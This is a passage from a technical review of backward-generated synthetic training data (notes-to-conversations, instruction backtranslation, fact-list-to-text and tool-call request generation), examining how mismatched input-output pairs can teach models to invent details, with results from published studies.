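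For a model that writes notes, omissions from the conversation are worse than additions, because the model is then trained to produce details that its input doesn't support. Additions can be dangerous too. If the generator has the patient mention a penicillin allergy that isn't in the note, the model learns to leave allergies out. But much of what a generator adds is small talk, which a note should leave out anyway.

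A developer can repair the lisinopril pair by adding the dose to the conversation. Most pipeline developers have tried to make the conversation complete, but if every training conversation is complete, the model gets no examples of what to write when nobody mentions a dose. The developer can instead keep the conversation and write a new note from it, which would say only "Start lisinopril once daily".

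### Checklists, role-play and polishing

*UMASS_BioNLP at MEDIQA-Chat 2023* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a University of Massachusetts system for a competition in which teams generated conversations from notes. A program first extracts the medical terms from the note to make a checklist. One copy of ChatGPT then plays the doctor and another plays the patient, and both can see the note. In each round, the doctor asks about up to four terms from the checklist. A third copy checks whether the conversation contains all the essential information. A later prompt tells the model to delete anything in the conversation that it cannot find in the note.

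The checklist and the monitor help keep the conversation from omitting details in the note, while the deletion prompt is meant to remove details that the note doesn't contain. Such additions are a less serious fault than omissions when the data is used to train a note-writing model. The deletion prompt could even cause omissions if the model deletes something that is in the note, although the prompt also asks it to keep all the listed terms.

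In *NoteChat*, the same team (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) developed this approach into a three-stage system and applied it to published case reports. In the planning stage, a model drafts a conversation around terms from the report. The system keeps only the order of the terms as a checklist and crosses off each one once the new conversation uses it. In the role-play stage, the doctor may not add treatments or ask questions that the report cannot answer, and the patient must use everyday language and avoid test results and doses. In the polish stage, the model rewrites the conversation twice under ten rules, which include using every listed term. The prompt also requires the doctor to state all the numbers in the report.

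An experiment supports using the checklist. When NoteChat ran without the planning stage and its list, human judges preferred its conversations to GPT-4's only 38% of the time, and Wang and colleagues found them coherent but lacking in information. When the system had the list in random order, GPT-4 as a judge preferred NoteChat 54% of the time, up from 32%, but human judges did so only 40% of the time because the conversations jumped between topics. These percentages measure preference and don't show how many facts were missing.

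A checklist of terms can also miss an omitted dose, because it counts a drug as covered once the conversation names it. One case report lists a woman's three medicines with their doses. In GPT-4's version of the conversation, the patient recites every dose, while NoteChat's patient names the same drugs without doses. The five medical practitioners whom Wang and colleagues interviewed thought omitting the doses was more realistic. They said synthetic conversations generally contained too much of the note, and gave doses as an example. But they were judging the conversation by itself. NoteChat's version is worse as training input for a note-writing model, because the report paired with it still contains the doses.

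The automatic scores show the same tension between realism and completeness. They come from 20 notes for which people had also written conversations. All figures are percentages.

| Source of the conversation | Medical terms from the human conversation that it includes | Its own medical terms that are also in the human conversation | Word overlap with the note (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.8 | 67.5 | 43.7 |
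| GPT-4 | 45.7 | 71.5 | 52.7 |
| NoteChat | 51.2 | 48.2 | 37.2 |
| People | – | – | 35.3 |

Conversations by people overlap with the note the least, and NoteChat's overlap is closest to theirs. The paper treats this as a strength, but a developer of note-writing software needs to know what share of the note's facts appears in the conversation. The first two columns don't measure this because they compare one conversation with another.

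Wang and colleagues also used the data to train the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to write notes. Its word overlap with reference notes was 22.1% without further training, 23.8% after training on NoteChat, 38.4% after training on human-made pairs and 43.8% after training on both. The synthetic pairs were useful mainly as a supplement. But invented details can raise word overlap, as they did for the Wikipedia biographies, so these scores do not show whether NoteChat made the model invent more or less.

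### A polisher that cannot reject anything

In *MedSynth*, GPT-4o writes the notes as well as the conversations. It invents a scenario for one of 2,001 diagnosis codes, writes a note, and turns the note into a conversation. A second prompt, the polisher, is meant to ensure that the conversation covers the whole note. It instructs the model to include small talk and casual speech and to have the doctor mention every number and medical concept in the note, but it returns a new conversation instead of a list of missing facts. Earlier in the pipeline, a judge can reject an implausible scenario and explain why, but no step rejects a conversation that omits a dose given in the note.

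Models do not always follow such long instructions. MedSynth's generator prompt sets a minimum of 80 utterances, but the finished conversations average 47 turns. NoteChat's polish prompt specifies 30 to 40, but a sample of 10,000 conversations averaged about 25. A model that misses a length target could also miss the instruction to include every number.

The MedSynth paper tests the pipeline without its scenario judge and with other language models, but never without the polisher. Its main results do not isolate the polisher's effect either. A jury of three language models compared notes by a model trained only on MedSynth with notes by one trained only on NoteChat, and preferred the MedSynth model's notes for 95% of the test conversations. Much of that gap may come from format, because NoteChat's case reports do not follow the standard layout of a clinical note. When both models had also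 been trained on ACI-BENCH, the jury's preference for the MedSynth model fell to 60%, and three medical professionals preferred each model's notes for 20 conversations.

One of the paper's examples suggests that some unsupported details got through. A man with rheumatoid arthritis sees a doctor about a swollen knee. In the reference note, the doctor plans to test his blood. In the note from the model trained only on MedSynth, the blood results are already normal and the level of one drug is in the right range. That note also includes a referral to "Dr. Emily Carter, a rheumatologist", who does not appear in the reference. The NoteChat model's note retells the visit almost line by line and contains none of these details. The paper does not print the conversation, so they may have come up in it.

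The doctor's name, though, probably comes from MedSynth's instructions for writing notes, which require every referral to name a doctor and tell the model to make up a realistic name if there is none. This is harmless unless the name is missing from the conversation, in which case a model trained on the pair to write notes learns to make up names too.

### Writing the note again from the conversation

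In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, a different team, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro turn 1,291 outpatient notes from a public collection into conversations. The prompt asked for all pertinent details but also let the model expand on them. Gemini then wrote a new note from each conversation, under the instruction "Only include information contained in the dialogue." The new note replaced the original in the training pair. The team also had Gemini write new notes for the ACI-BENCH conversations they used in training.

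In the lisinopril example, the first step might still lose the dose. But the second step would write the new note from the conversation, so the note should also lack the dose and the pair would be aligned. If the first step had invented a penicillin allergy, the new note could include it because the conversation would support it. Nobody has to compare the conversation with the original note, because that note is no longer part of the pair. Hegselmann and colleagues' students got a similar result for hospital summaries by removing unsupported details by hand.

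The forward step moves the risk to Gemini, which can still add its own details. The required format encourages this because it requires an assessment of each problem, "such as medical reasoning", and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a busy doctor may not explain all of that reasoning to the patient. They considered having physicians correct Gemini's notes, but decided that this would take too long and that the notes were good enough. Their main reason for rewriting the notes was to standardize them rather than to ground them, because the existing notes varied widely in layout and quality and the physicians on the team wanted a single format.

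The team used these pairs to train LLaMA-Clinic, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They first trained the model further on hospital discharge summaries, then used ordinary fine-tuning on half of the pairs and preference training on the other half. The preference training used Gemini's note as the better example and the model's own note as the worse one. Finally, three physicians chose the best and worst of the model's notes for ACI-BENCH conversations and corrected small errors in the best ones.

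Three other physicians then read 40 ACI-BENCH conversations, each with a note by a physician, one by LLaMA-Clinic and one by Gemini. Without knowing who or what had written each note, they scored it from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and readiness for use. LLaMA-Clinic's notes scored at least 3, or "acceptable", on all three criteria in 90.4% of the evaluations. For the section on assessment and treatment plans, its readiness score averaged 0.1 higher than the physicians' (4.2 against 4.1 in the abstract, 4.1 against 4.0 in the results section). Its accuracy score was slightly lower than theirs, and Gemini scored highest on every criterion. The team did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

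These scores do not rule out invented details in the notes. Under the scoring rules, a note with "some minor content" that was wrong or fabricated could still get a 3 for accuracy, and reviewers could accept reasonable medical reasoning that nobody had stated. One physician also judged the possible harm from notes that he had marked down for accuracy or completeness. He rated only one above the lowest level of risk, and that note came from Gemini, the model that had supplied the training notes.

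No experiment in the paper isolates the effect of the forward step. The closest comparison is between the training rounds before and after the team introduced the standard format. But Gemini wrote the notes for the 1,291 synthetic conversations in both rounds, and the team also shortened the preference training. Even the untrained chat model scored higher in the second round (0.45 against 0.37 for the assessment and plan), which suggests that the reference notes had also changed. Researchers could test the effect directly by training one model on the conversations with their original notes and another on the same conversations with the rewritten notes, then counting the unsupported details in each model's output.

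The pairs alone do not explain LLaMA-Clinic's final quality either. After ordinary fine-tuning, the version that became LLaMA-Clinic had a word overlap with Gemini's notes of 0.35 for the patient's account and 0.31 for the assessment and plan. The original chat model had scored 0.36 and 0.45. The new model moved ahead only after preference training, with scores of 0.49 and 0.52.

### Conversations that are too predictable

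Rewriting the note does not make a synthetic conversation more realistic. Wang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 2.79 for their synthetic data and 5.62 for ACI-BENCH. This means the model was roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among three equally likely options in the synthetic data, and among five or six in ACI-BENCH. The team therefore left the synthetic conversations out of the final stage of training. Real visits may be even harder to predict than ACI-BENCH, because its conversations are role-played.

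One remedy is to add noise, such as speech-recognition errors, to the synthetic text. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) survey the field and present thirteen of their projects. One trained a model to route ambulance reports to the right part of a hospital. When the training data lacked versions with speech-recognition errors, the model's F1 score fell by 6.6 points for choosing the care area and 10.6 points for choosing the medical specialty.

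Noise in the input can also misalign a pair that otherwise matches. In another project, GPT-4o turned casualty records into 500 battlefield radio transcripts with static and lost signals, each paired with a correct record. If static hides a blood pressure reading that is still in the record, the pair trains a model to guess the reading. To prevent this, a developer would have to blank the reading in the record too. Apartsin and Aperstein do not report whether the project did so.

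Almost all of the thirteen projects tested their models on more synthetic text. The main exception, which sorted patients' questions about medicines by risk, tested on real questions and used synthetic ones only to add rare, critical cases to the training data. Apartsin and Aperstein write that strong results on real communication after training only on synthetic communication are "still largely outstanding", meaning mostly not yet shown. They also warn that a model that reviews generated text may approve the generator's errors if it has the same blind spots. That risk applies to all three polishing steps described above, since in each case the same model wrote and revised the conversation. The survey calls for automated audits that treat omission as seriously as fabrication.

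## Instructions generated backwards from web text

Unlike a model that only writes clinical notes, a general assistant must answer almost any request. The web has plenty of articles, guides and stories that could serve as example answers, but few come with a matching request. Since 2023, several teams have had a language model read a web text and invent the request, much as other developers generate a user's query from a finished tool call. The request is often only a sentence or two, while the text may run to thousands of words, so the input supports little of the output.

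### From sentences to web pages

The method takes its name from back-translation, which pairs a human-written sentence with a machine-translated input. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) found that adding such pairs to a translation model's training data raised BLEU by 2.8 to 3.7 points between English and German, and by 2.1 to 3.4 points from Turkish to English.

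The same arrangement seemed safer for training assistants, because a model learns to write like its training outputs and only reads the inputs. The main alternative was to have a language model write both the inputs and the outputs. *LongForm* (Köksal, Schick and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that only 54% of the examples in Self-Instruct, a dataset made that way, were valid.

This reasoning ignores the difference in content, which is small between a sentence and its translation but large between an instruction and an article.

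### Instruction backtranslation step by step

The best-known version for assistants comes from a team at Meta. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, worked as follows:

1. They took 3,200 instructions with good answers, all written by people, and fine-tuned a copy of the language model LLaMA to predict the instruction from the answer. This is the backward model.
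2. They extracted 502,133 passages from web pages, each the text under a heading, and had the backward model write an instruction for every passage.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of LLaMA on the same 3,200 examples in the usual direction. This forward model then rated each new pair from 1 to 5.
4. They kept the pairs with the highest scores and trained a better forward model on these and the original examples.
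5. The better model rated all the pairs again, and they trained the final model on its selection.

The last selection had 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the candidates. To test the final model, Humpback, the team had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 preferred the answers of the largest original version, with 65 billion parameters, for 83.7% of the prompts (its win rate). Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 human-written examples, had a win rate of 71.8%.

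Li and colleagues also tested whether the selection mattered, using a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding more unselected pairs to the training data did not improve the model's win rate, but when they trained it only on highly rated pairs, the win rate kept rising as they added more. Selection made the answers more appealing to GPT-4, but this does not show whether it removed misaligned pairs.

### What the score measures

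The scoring prompt asks whether the text is a good example of how an AI assistant should respond to the instruction. A text gets a 1 if it is incomplete, off-topic or promotional, or if it describes the writer's personal experience. It gets a 3 if it is helpful but reads like a blog post, and a 5 if it is focused and well written, shows expert knowledge and has no irrelevant sentences.

None of these criteria covers whether the instruction supports the facts in the text. Some unsupported details would still lower the score, because it penalises personal experiences. But a relevant but unsupported date or price would not lower the score, and might raise it by making the writer seem expert.

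The lengths of the selected pairs support the same conclusion. The table gives average lengths in characters, and the last column is the text's length divided by the instruction's.

| Pairs | Instruction | Text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human examples | 148 | 1,072 | 7.2 |
| All generated pairs | 352 | 1,722 | 4.9 |
| Score of at least 4 | 206 | 1,985 | 9.6 |
| Highest scores | 115 | 1,663 | 14.5 |

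The highest-scoring pairs had instructions only a third as long as the average candidate's, though their texts were about the same length. Length is a rough guide to content, and some of the long instructions may have been rambling or repetitive. Still, nothing suggests that the filter favoured instructions containing more of the text's facts, and it may have favoured those containing fewer.

The scorer also judged quality inaccurately. One of the authors labeled 250 pairs as high or low quality, rating a fifth of them high. The second-round scorer found 44% of the high-quality pairs, and only 52% of the pairs it selected were high quality. GPT-4 found 92%, and 88% of its selections were high quality. A better scorer would have produced a cleaner dataset, but it would still have judged the answer's quality, not whether the answer was supported.

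Two of the paper's generated instructions illustrate the distinction. One is a request for the most popular diamond cuts of the Art Deco era, paired with a text that gives 1902 as the year Joseph Asscher invented his cut. The date isn't in the instruction, but it is a public fact that a model might already have learned. In the other, the owner of a business called Inclusive Sports Coaching wants advice on what to put in materials for parents. The paired text is the business's own web page, where it recommends a programme of 8 or 12 sessions with a progress report halfway through. No model could work out those details from the request, so the pair trains it to make up details about a business's services.

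### A festival and four instructions

Suppose a web article reads: "The Millbrook Lantern Festival opens on 14 September. Its director, Ana Reyes, expects 3,000 visitors. Tickets cost £12." It makes six claims: that the event is a festival, what it is called, when it opens, who directs it, how many people should come and what a ticket costs. A backward model could write any of these instructions for it:

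| Generated instruction | Claims it supports |
|---|---|
| Write about this festival. | 1 of 6 |
| Write about the Millbrook Lantern Festival. Mention the opening date, the director, the expected attendance and the ticket price. | 2 of 6 |
| Write about the Millbrook Lantern Festival, which opens on 14 September. Tickets cost £12. | 4 of 6 |
| Write about the Millbrook Lantern Festival, which opens on 14 September. Tickets cost £12. The director, Ana Reyes, expects 3,000 visitors. | 6 of 6 |

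The first instruction trains the model to supply a name, a date, a director, an attendance figure and a price. After training on thousands of similar articles, the model will fill in typical values for a festival that was not in its training data.

The second instruction is the second-longest but supports only one more claim than the first. It names the kinds of detail to include without giving their values. Pairs like this could teach a model to leave out the price unless someone asks for it, which would be useful, but the model would still make one up when asked. The third instruction is shorter and supports twice as many claims because it contains values. A developer who wants to narrow the gap should therefore look at which facts an instruction contains, not its length.

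The fourth instruction includes the details that the others lacked, but the article now does little more than reword it. This pair teaches the model to turn facts into prose, but not to decide what an article needs. People also rarely write such complete requests, and, like the complete doctor-patient conversations, this pair doesn't teach the model what to do when details are missing. A developer could instead keep the short instruction and change the article so that it leaves blanks for the date and price or asks the user for them.

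These details do no harm in a short story, because someone who asks for a story wants the model to invent the characters. They become a problem when one dataset mixes stories with news, company pages and biographies, and the instruction doesn't make clear whether the model may invent details.

### Reverse instructions for longer texts

Köksal and colleagues published a simpler version of the method, called "reverse instructions", a few months before the Meta team. They showed GPT-3 each of 15,000 texts and asked what instruction the text could answer, rather than training a backward model. Of these texts, 10,000 came from the web and 5,000 were the openings of Wikipedia articles. They varied the prompt so that half of the results were formal instructions, 30% were informal chat messages and 20% were search queries.

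Crowd workers judged 97 of 100 instructions relevant to their texts. This is a weak test, because an instruction can be relevant and still support almost none of the details in the text. One text gives the start and end dates of the African second round of qualifying for the 2006 football World Cup, but its instruction, "Explain the 2006 FIFA World Cup qualification process", does not mention Africa or the round. Another text is about the writer's love of pizza rolls, and its instruction is "Describe your favorite snack food." That pair trains a model to claim a favourite snack, much as the Wikipedia conversations trained models to claim hobbies.

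For 30% of the examples, the team did add one hidden property of the text to the input by stating the desired length, such as a number of sentences or "Respond briefly". A model trained on these examples can learn that length depends on the request. In principle, a developer could also state other properties, such as whether the text should contain specific names and figures.

Köksal and colleagues examined the failures by hand and found that most came from detailed texts such as news. The instructions were relevant, but the texts contained much more than the instructions required, which could lead the trained models to give long answers to simple questions. They say this happened infrequently but give no count. This is still some of the most direct evidence from this line of work that excess content in the training texts changes what a model writes.

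In *Suri*, Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024) used much longer instructions. They collected 20,000 human-written texts of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 words and had GPT-4-turbo write an instruction for each, with a main goal and about ten constraints. A constraint can concern style, such as using short, choppy sentences, or content, such as mentioning a painting with a leopard in it. They prompted the model to include specific elements from the text but not to quote it directly.

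Even with ten constraints each, these instructions average 347 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the texts average 4,371. The texts are almost 13 times as long, so most of their details cannot be in the input. By the team's automatic count, 56% of the constraints were also broad, applying to large parts of the text.

To validate the pairs, three annotators read 30 of them and found that the text fully satisfied about 87% of the constraints and partly satisfied the rest. This would catch text that omits something the instruction asks for, but it would miss added details, because nobody checked which details in the text the instruction supports.

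About a third of the texts are fan fiction, a third come from a collection of books, and a third are everyday web writing, including blog posts and obituaries. Invented details are welcome in the fiction but not in an obituary. If an obituary's instruction gives the tone and the main events but not the names of the children, the pair trains a model to make up the names of a dead person's children.

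Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, in two ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning. The other also used a corrupted copy of each instruction, in which GPT-4-turbo had changed the constraints slightly so that the text no longer met them. With x as the real instruction, x′ as the corrupted one and y as the text, the loss was

loss = −log p(y|x) − 0.4 · log σ(log [odds(y|x) / odds(y|x′)]),

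where odds means p/(1 − p) and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The second term is small when the text is much more probable under the real instruction than under the corrupted one.

This made the model more sensitive to the instruction. When the instruction contained one constraint, the new model gave the text a higher probability under the real instruction than under the other one 98.4% of the time, compared with 81.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 62.5% before any fine-tuning. But the second term does little to discourage unsupported details. A ticket price that neither instruction mentions gets about the same probability under both, so it barely affects the comparison, while the first term still rewards the model for writing it.

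The evaluation rewarded detail as well. Both models satisfied about two-thirds of the constraints in new instructions, and annotators preferred the second model's texts for informativeness 73% of the time. Informativeness meant giving more details about a constraint, which is a sensible criterion for a story but can reward invented details in an obituary. The paper lists the overlap of information between instruction and text among the features for future study.

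### Rewriting the web text

The methods so far leave the web text largely as it is. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds a step that rewrites it. As in the Meta method, a backward model first writes an instruction for each web text, and a forward model scores the pairs. A chat version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters then receives the instruction and the web text and rewrites the text as a better answer.

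They trained models on pairs with and without each step. The first two columns of results are win rates against text-davinci-003, as before. The last column comes from a stricter test of the 70B models, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent and corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. ShareGPT is a collection of conversations people had with ChatGPT.

| Training pairs | 7B model | 70B model | 70B model, stricter test |
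|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, filtered by score | 71.7 | 87.4 | 16.7 |
| Rewritten text, no filter | 73.4 | 90.5 | 17.4 |
| Filtered, then rewritten | 74.4 | 91.7 | 16.7 |
| Pairs from the Meta study | 70.8 | 88.2 | 15.9 |
| ShareGPT | 72.7 | 88.6 | 18.4 |

On the original test, rewriting helped more than filtering, and using both worked best. On the stricter test, adding rewriting to filtered pairs made no difference, and ShareGPT did better than any of the generated data, though Nguyen and colleagues consider the differences on that test too small to emphasise. Rewriting therefore made answers more attractive to one judge, but how much it helped depended on the test.

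Nothing in the rewriting procedure requires the model to remove facts that are missing from the instruction. The prompt tells the model to copy text where possible and to try not to add facts that are missing from the draft. The rewritten texts are only about 6% shorter than the filtered web texts (468 tokens against 499).

The paper's three examples turned out differently. In the first, the instruction is to write a press release in which Apple announces that it has acquired the music app Shazam. The web text, as printed, is a single sentence, and the instruction supports most of it. The rewritten version adds quotations from the chief executives of both companies and a history of the app. Rewriting therefore made a nearly aligned pair badly misaligned, even though the prompt discouraged new facts.

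In the second example, the question is why nobody rides the train in San Jose. The rewritten text drops some of the article's figures, such as the cost per passenger, and keeps others, such as the price of a planned extension. It also adds a claim, absent from the article, that the system mainly serves the downtown area. In the third example, the question is about the Chicago Symphony Orchestra's first tour of Russia and Eastern Europe. The rewriter took the answer from a cluttered web page and put it first, but kept a paragraph congratulating a conductor on an unrelated award. In these examples, rewriting improves the style and organisation but also removes some details and adds others.

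Nguyen and colleagues also compared backward construction with forward synthesis, though not in those terms. They had the same chat model answer the same 25,600 instructions directly, without the web texts. A 70B model trained on these answers had a win rate of 87.6%, compared with 90.2% for one trained on the rewritten texts. On the stricter test, the two models were almost equal, at 17.8% and 17.9%.

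The orchestra example shows a weakness of forward synthesis from such short inputs. Without the web page, the chat model dated the tour to 1971 and described a Grammy-winning recording from it. The web page dates the orchestra's first trip to the Soviet Union to November 1990 and lists two different recordings. When an instruction requires facts it does not contain, the generator must answer from memory, and its mistakes become training data. In such cases, an accurate web text is a better source for the answer, though a model trained on it may still learn to guess.

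### Neutral sentences and generic questions

Two studies from 2026 generate inputs backwards for narrower purposes, and they differ in how much of the output they try to preserve.

In *RT-SFT*, Liu and Koehn (2026) train models to rewrite sentences in a particular style, such as Shakespearean English or expert medical prose. They have plenty of sentences in each style but few plain versions of them. To make plain versions, they translate each sentence into Chinese or German and back into English, which tends to replace distinctive phrasing with something generic. They then use the plain sentence as the input and the original as the output.

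The gap between input and output is much smaller here than with web articles, but a round trip can still lose content. If "hypertensive urgency" comes back as "high blood pressure", the severity appears only in the output, and the pair trains the model to make ordinary conditions sound more serious. The researchers partly address this for names and technical terms. A language model lists terms from the plain sentences with their counterparts in the originals, and when a listed term occurs in a new sentence, the prompt suggests the counterpart. The prompts include these suggestions during training as well as in use, so the input contains some of the information that the round trip removed.

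New sentences also go through round-trip translation before reaching the model, so that they resemble the training inputs. This improved the style of the outputs in all four areas tested, but the model does not receive any detail that the translation loses. Liu and Koehn evaluate style with a classifier and content with BLEU. The BLEU score would fall if the model replaced a correct term, but it does not distinguish invented facts from harmless rewording.

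Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed details from their inputs in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They were studying how fine-tuning on narrow, harmful data can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. ("Misalignment" in their title refers to a model's values, not to mismatched input-output pairs.) To test whether human-written web texts about villains, manipulation and domination could have this effect, they needed a user's question for each text.

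Their prompt asks for a "concise, generic user question" that could come up in any conversation, and it forbids the names of characters, books or other works. This suits their aim of connecting the attitudes in a text with ordinary requests, but it also means the question gives no basis for any fictional name in the text. An earlier filter scores each text partly on whether it makes sense by itself, and a text that introduces its own characters can pass even though the question mentions none of them.

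The team trained models on 1,000 of these pairs after cleaning up the web formatting. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers on the same themes. At the lowest learning rate, Gemma 2 9B gave incoherent answers 46% of the time after training on the web-text pairs and 5% after training on the synthetic pairs. Vetter and colleagues suggest that web text may not fit the format used with chat models. Questions that had little to do with their answers could also have contributed, but both the questions and the answers differed between the two datasets, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

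### The missing measurement

None of these studies counted invented details in the output of a model trained on backward-generated instructions, and a search found no other study that did. Köksal and colleagues mention hallucination as a possible limitation of their models, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that both web texts and rewriting could increase it. The evidence that this method teaches models to invent details therefore comes from the averaging argument and from other tasks, such as the hospital summaries.

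Win rates don't measure how often a model invents details. A judge that sees only a request and two answers has no source to check them against, and it may prefer the answer with more specific details. One example in Li and colleagues' paper suggests that training on the web pairs improved the model. The request was for an email confirming a meeting, with no date or time given. The model trained only on the 3,200 human examples wrote that the meeting was on April 23rd at 10 AM. The model also trained on the web pairs left blanks for the date and time, although it ended by looking forward to meeting "next week". Li and colleagues chose this example to show better writing, so it is weak evidence about how often either model invents details.

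Researchers could test this directly with fairly few resources by training three models on the same set of web articles. The first would train with short instructions, the second with instructions that include the articles' names, dates and prices, and the third with short instructions and articles without those details. The researchers could then ask each model, and the original model without this training, to write announcements for made-up festivals. They would count every specific detail in the announcements that was not in the request. Because the festivals would not exist, no model could have learned the right details beforehand. If the averaging argument holds for this kind of data, the first model should invent the most details.

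## Fact lists and tool calls as starting points for generated text

Instruction backtranslation creates misaligned pairs because a one-line request cannot supply the details in a whole article. But when the output is a list of five facts, a generated input text can easily state them all. The case for backward construction is strongest here, because a model can often write an input that matches such a short output even if it could not have produced the output itself.

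### From a list of facts to a text

In *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation*, Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to closed information extraction, in which a model lists every fact in a text. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Ada Lind, place of birth, Bergen". "Closed" means that all entities and relations must come from a fixed catalogue, in this case 2.7 million entities and 888 relations from the public database Wikidata.

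The GPT-3.5 models of the time could not do this task because they lacked knowledge of the catalogue's entries. People do it slowly because they have to keep the whole catalogue in mind while looking for every possible fact. Writing text from a given fact is much easier. A model that receives the fact about Ada Lind only has to write "Ada Lind was born in Bergen", and the list already specifies which Bergen it is.

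The researchers first needed lists of facts that could plausibly occur together in one text. They treated Wikidata as a network of entities and collected facts by walking from one entity to the next, favoring entities already on the list. Such walks tend to return to a few well-connected entities. To prevent this, the researchers regularly lowered the probability of entities and relations they had sampled often, and started walks from rare ones. The rarest relation in their training data occurs 65 times. In REBEL, an earlier dataset, half of the relations occur 34 times or fewer.

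One GPT-3.5 model, code-davinci-002, then created the training data by writing texts for about 1.8 million fact lists. Another, text-davinci-003, wrote texts for a smaller test set. Each text was supposed to express all the facts on its list and no others.

REBEL, by contrast, uses rules of thumb to match existing texts with Wikidata facts. For comparison, Josifoski and colleagues took 50 of REBEL's fact lists, had both models write new texts for them, and had people mark which facts each text expressed.

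| Source of the texts | Facts in the text that are on the list | Facts on the list that are in the text |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL's original texts | 29.4% | 56.1% |
| code-davinci-002 | 57.4% | 70.4% |
| text-davinci-003 | 84.8% | 78.5% |

The last column shows the share of listed facts that the text supports. By this count, 44% of the facts on REBEL's lists had no basis in the text, compared with 22% for the better generator. A low figure in the middle column means that the text contains facts the list lacks, and training on such pairs teaches a model to leave facts out.

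In a second check of REBEL, researchers annotated 360 samples by hand and found that 93% of the listed facts were correct, but that the lists omitted 39% of the facts in the texts. The difference between this 93% and the first check's 56% is too large to be due to chance, so the two checks probably applied different standards. REBEL's main fault may be that its lists leave out facts that are in the texts.

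Josifoski and colleagues then trained two copies of a small T5 model, one on REBEL and one on the synthetic pairs.

| Test texts | Training data | Model's facts that were correct | Listed facts that the model found |
|---|---|---|---|
| By text-davinci-003 | REBEL | 49.1% | 26.7% |
| By text-davinci-003 | Synthetic | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| REBEL, annotated by hand | REBEL | 76.1% | 51.8% |
| REBEL, annotated by hand | Synthetic | 53.0% | 43.2% |

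The model trained on synthetic pairs did far better than the REBEL model on synthetic texts but worse on REBEL's texts, where nearly half of the facts it listed were wrong. Part of the gap on REBEL's texts comes from a few very common relations, which the REBEL model had seen often. When every relation had equal weight, the two models tied.

### When the text leaves out a fact

Backward construction works here only if the generated text expresses every fact on the list. Suppose the list gives Ada Lind's occupation and birthplace, but the text mentions only that she is an architect. The pair then trains the model to add a birthplace that isn't in the text, and it may well output Oslo for another Norwegian architect.

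Code-davinci-002 generated the training data, and about 30% of the listed facts were missing from its texts in this way. Yet 92% of the facts that the trained model listed for the better synthetic texts were correct, possibly because the lists cover 888 relations fairly evenly, which makes any particular missing fact hard to predict. The model searches for the most probable list, which will usually leave out such a fact, just as the likeliest-word rule left out uncommon prices.

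The score may also include lucky guesses, because it compares the model's list with the original list instead of the text. The model recovered 90.8% of the listed facts from texts by text-davinci-003, although annotators had judged that this generator's texts expressed only 78.5%. Those figures come from different lists, and the sampled lists may have been easier to put into words, but the model may also have guessed some facts that the text did not contain.

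Josifoski and colleagues suggest another reason for the errors on human-written text, which often contains information that the catalogue cannot express. For example, "He plays the guitar" does not identify the man. The synthetic texts were meant to contain only facts from the catalogue, so the model had little practice in skipping statements. When it met one it could not express, it tried anyway and made mistakes. The researchers propose adding such cases to the training data. Complete doctor-patient conversations had the same drawback.

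### A flight booking without a date

This problem is more serious with tool calls. An assistant books a flight by writing the name of a function and a value for each of its arguments, and ordinary software then carries out the call. Code contains many such calls but no matching user requests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its open models, describes taking real calls from code and having a model generate a user request for each.

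Suppose the call is `book_flight(from="Paris", to="Rome", date="2027-05-14")` and the generated request is "Book me a flight from Paris to Rome." The request sounds natural and fits the call, but it has no date, so training on this pair teaches the model to supply a date the user didn't give.

The ticket-booking function requires a date, so every call to it in the training data has one, whereas a restaurant listing can omit the price and a fact list can omit the birthplace. If the user gives no date, the model still has to write one. Always choosing the most likely word doesn't prevent this, because the model then writes the most likely date and the software books a ticket for that day.

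A value can have support even if it isn't in the user's message. The input usually also includes the earlier conversation, the results of earlier calls, and the function's definition, which may set a default such as one passenger. "Next Friday" supports a date if the input includes today's date. *FinToolSyn* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of tool calls in finance, gives the example of a company's internal code, which no user would know but another function can look up. The assistant should ask the user only when it has no other source for the value.

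### Counting invented values

In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built a test for this situation. They started with requests written by people, each paired with a correct tool call. For functions with at least two required arguments, they chose one argument and had a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, rewrite the request without its value. In a manual check of 50 rewritten requests, the value was missing from all of them.

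The model under test then chooses among four ready-made responses: answering directly, calling the function, asking for the missing value, or saying that it cannot help. Its choice is the response with the highest length-adjusted probability. If it chooses the call, Ross and colleagues count an invented argument. The table gives results for 1,062 requests with a missing value and 1,295 complete ones.

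| Model | Value missing: calls anyway | Value missing: asks for it | Request complete: calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% | 4% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34% | 64% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39% | 60% | 83% |
| xLAM 7B | 31% | 60% | 58% |

Llama called the function almost every time, whether or not the request included the information needed, so a test with only complete requests would have ranked it first. It belongs to the same family as the models in Meta's report, but its training included far more than generated requests, so the result does not show that those requests caused the behavior. The two Qwen models behaved much alike despite a tenfold difference in size.

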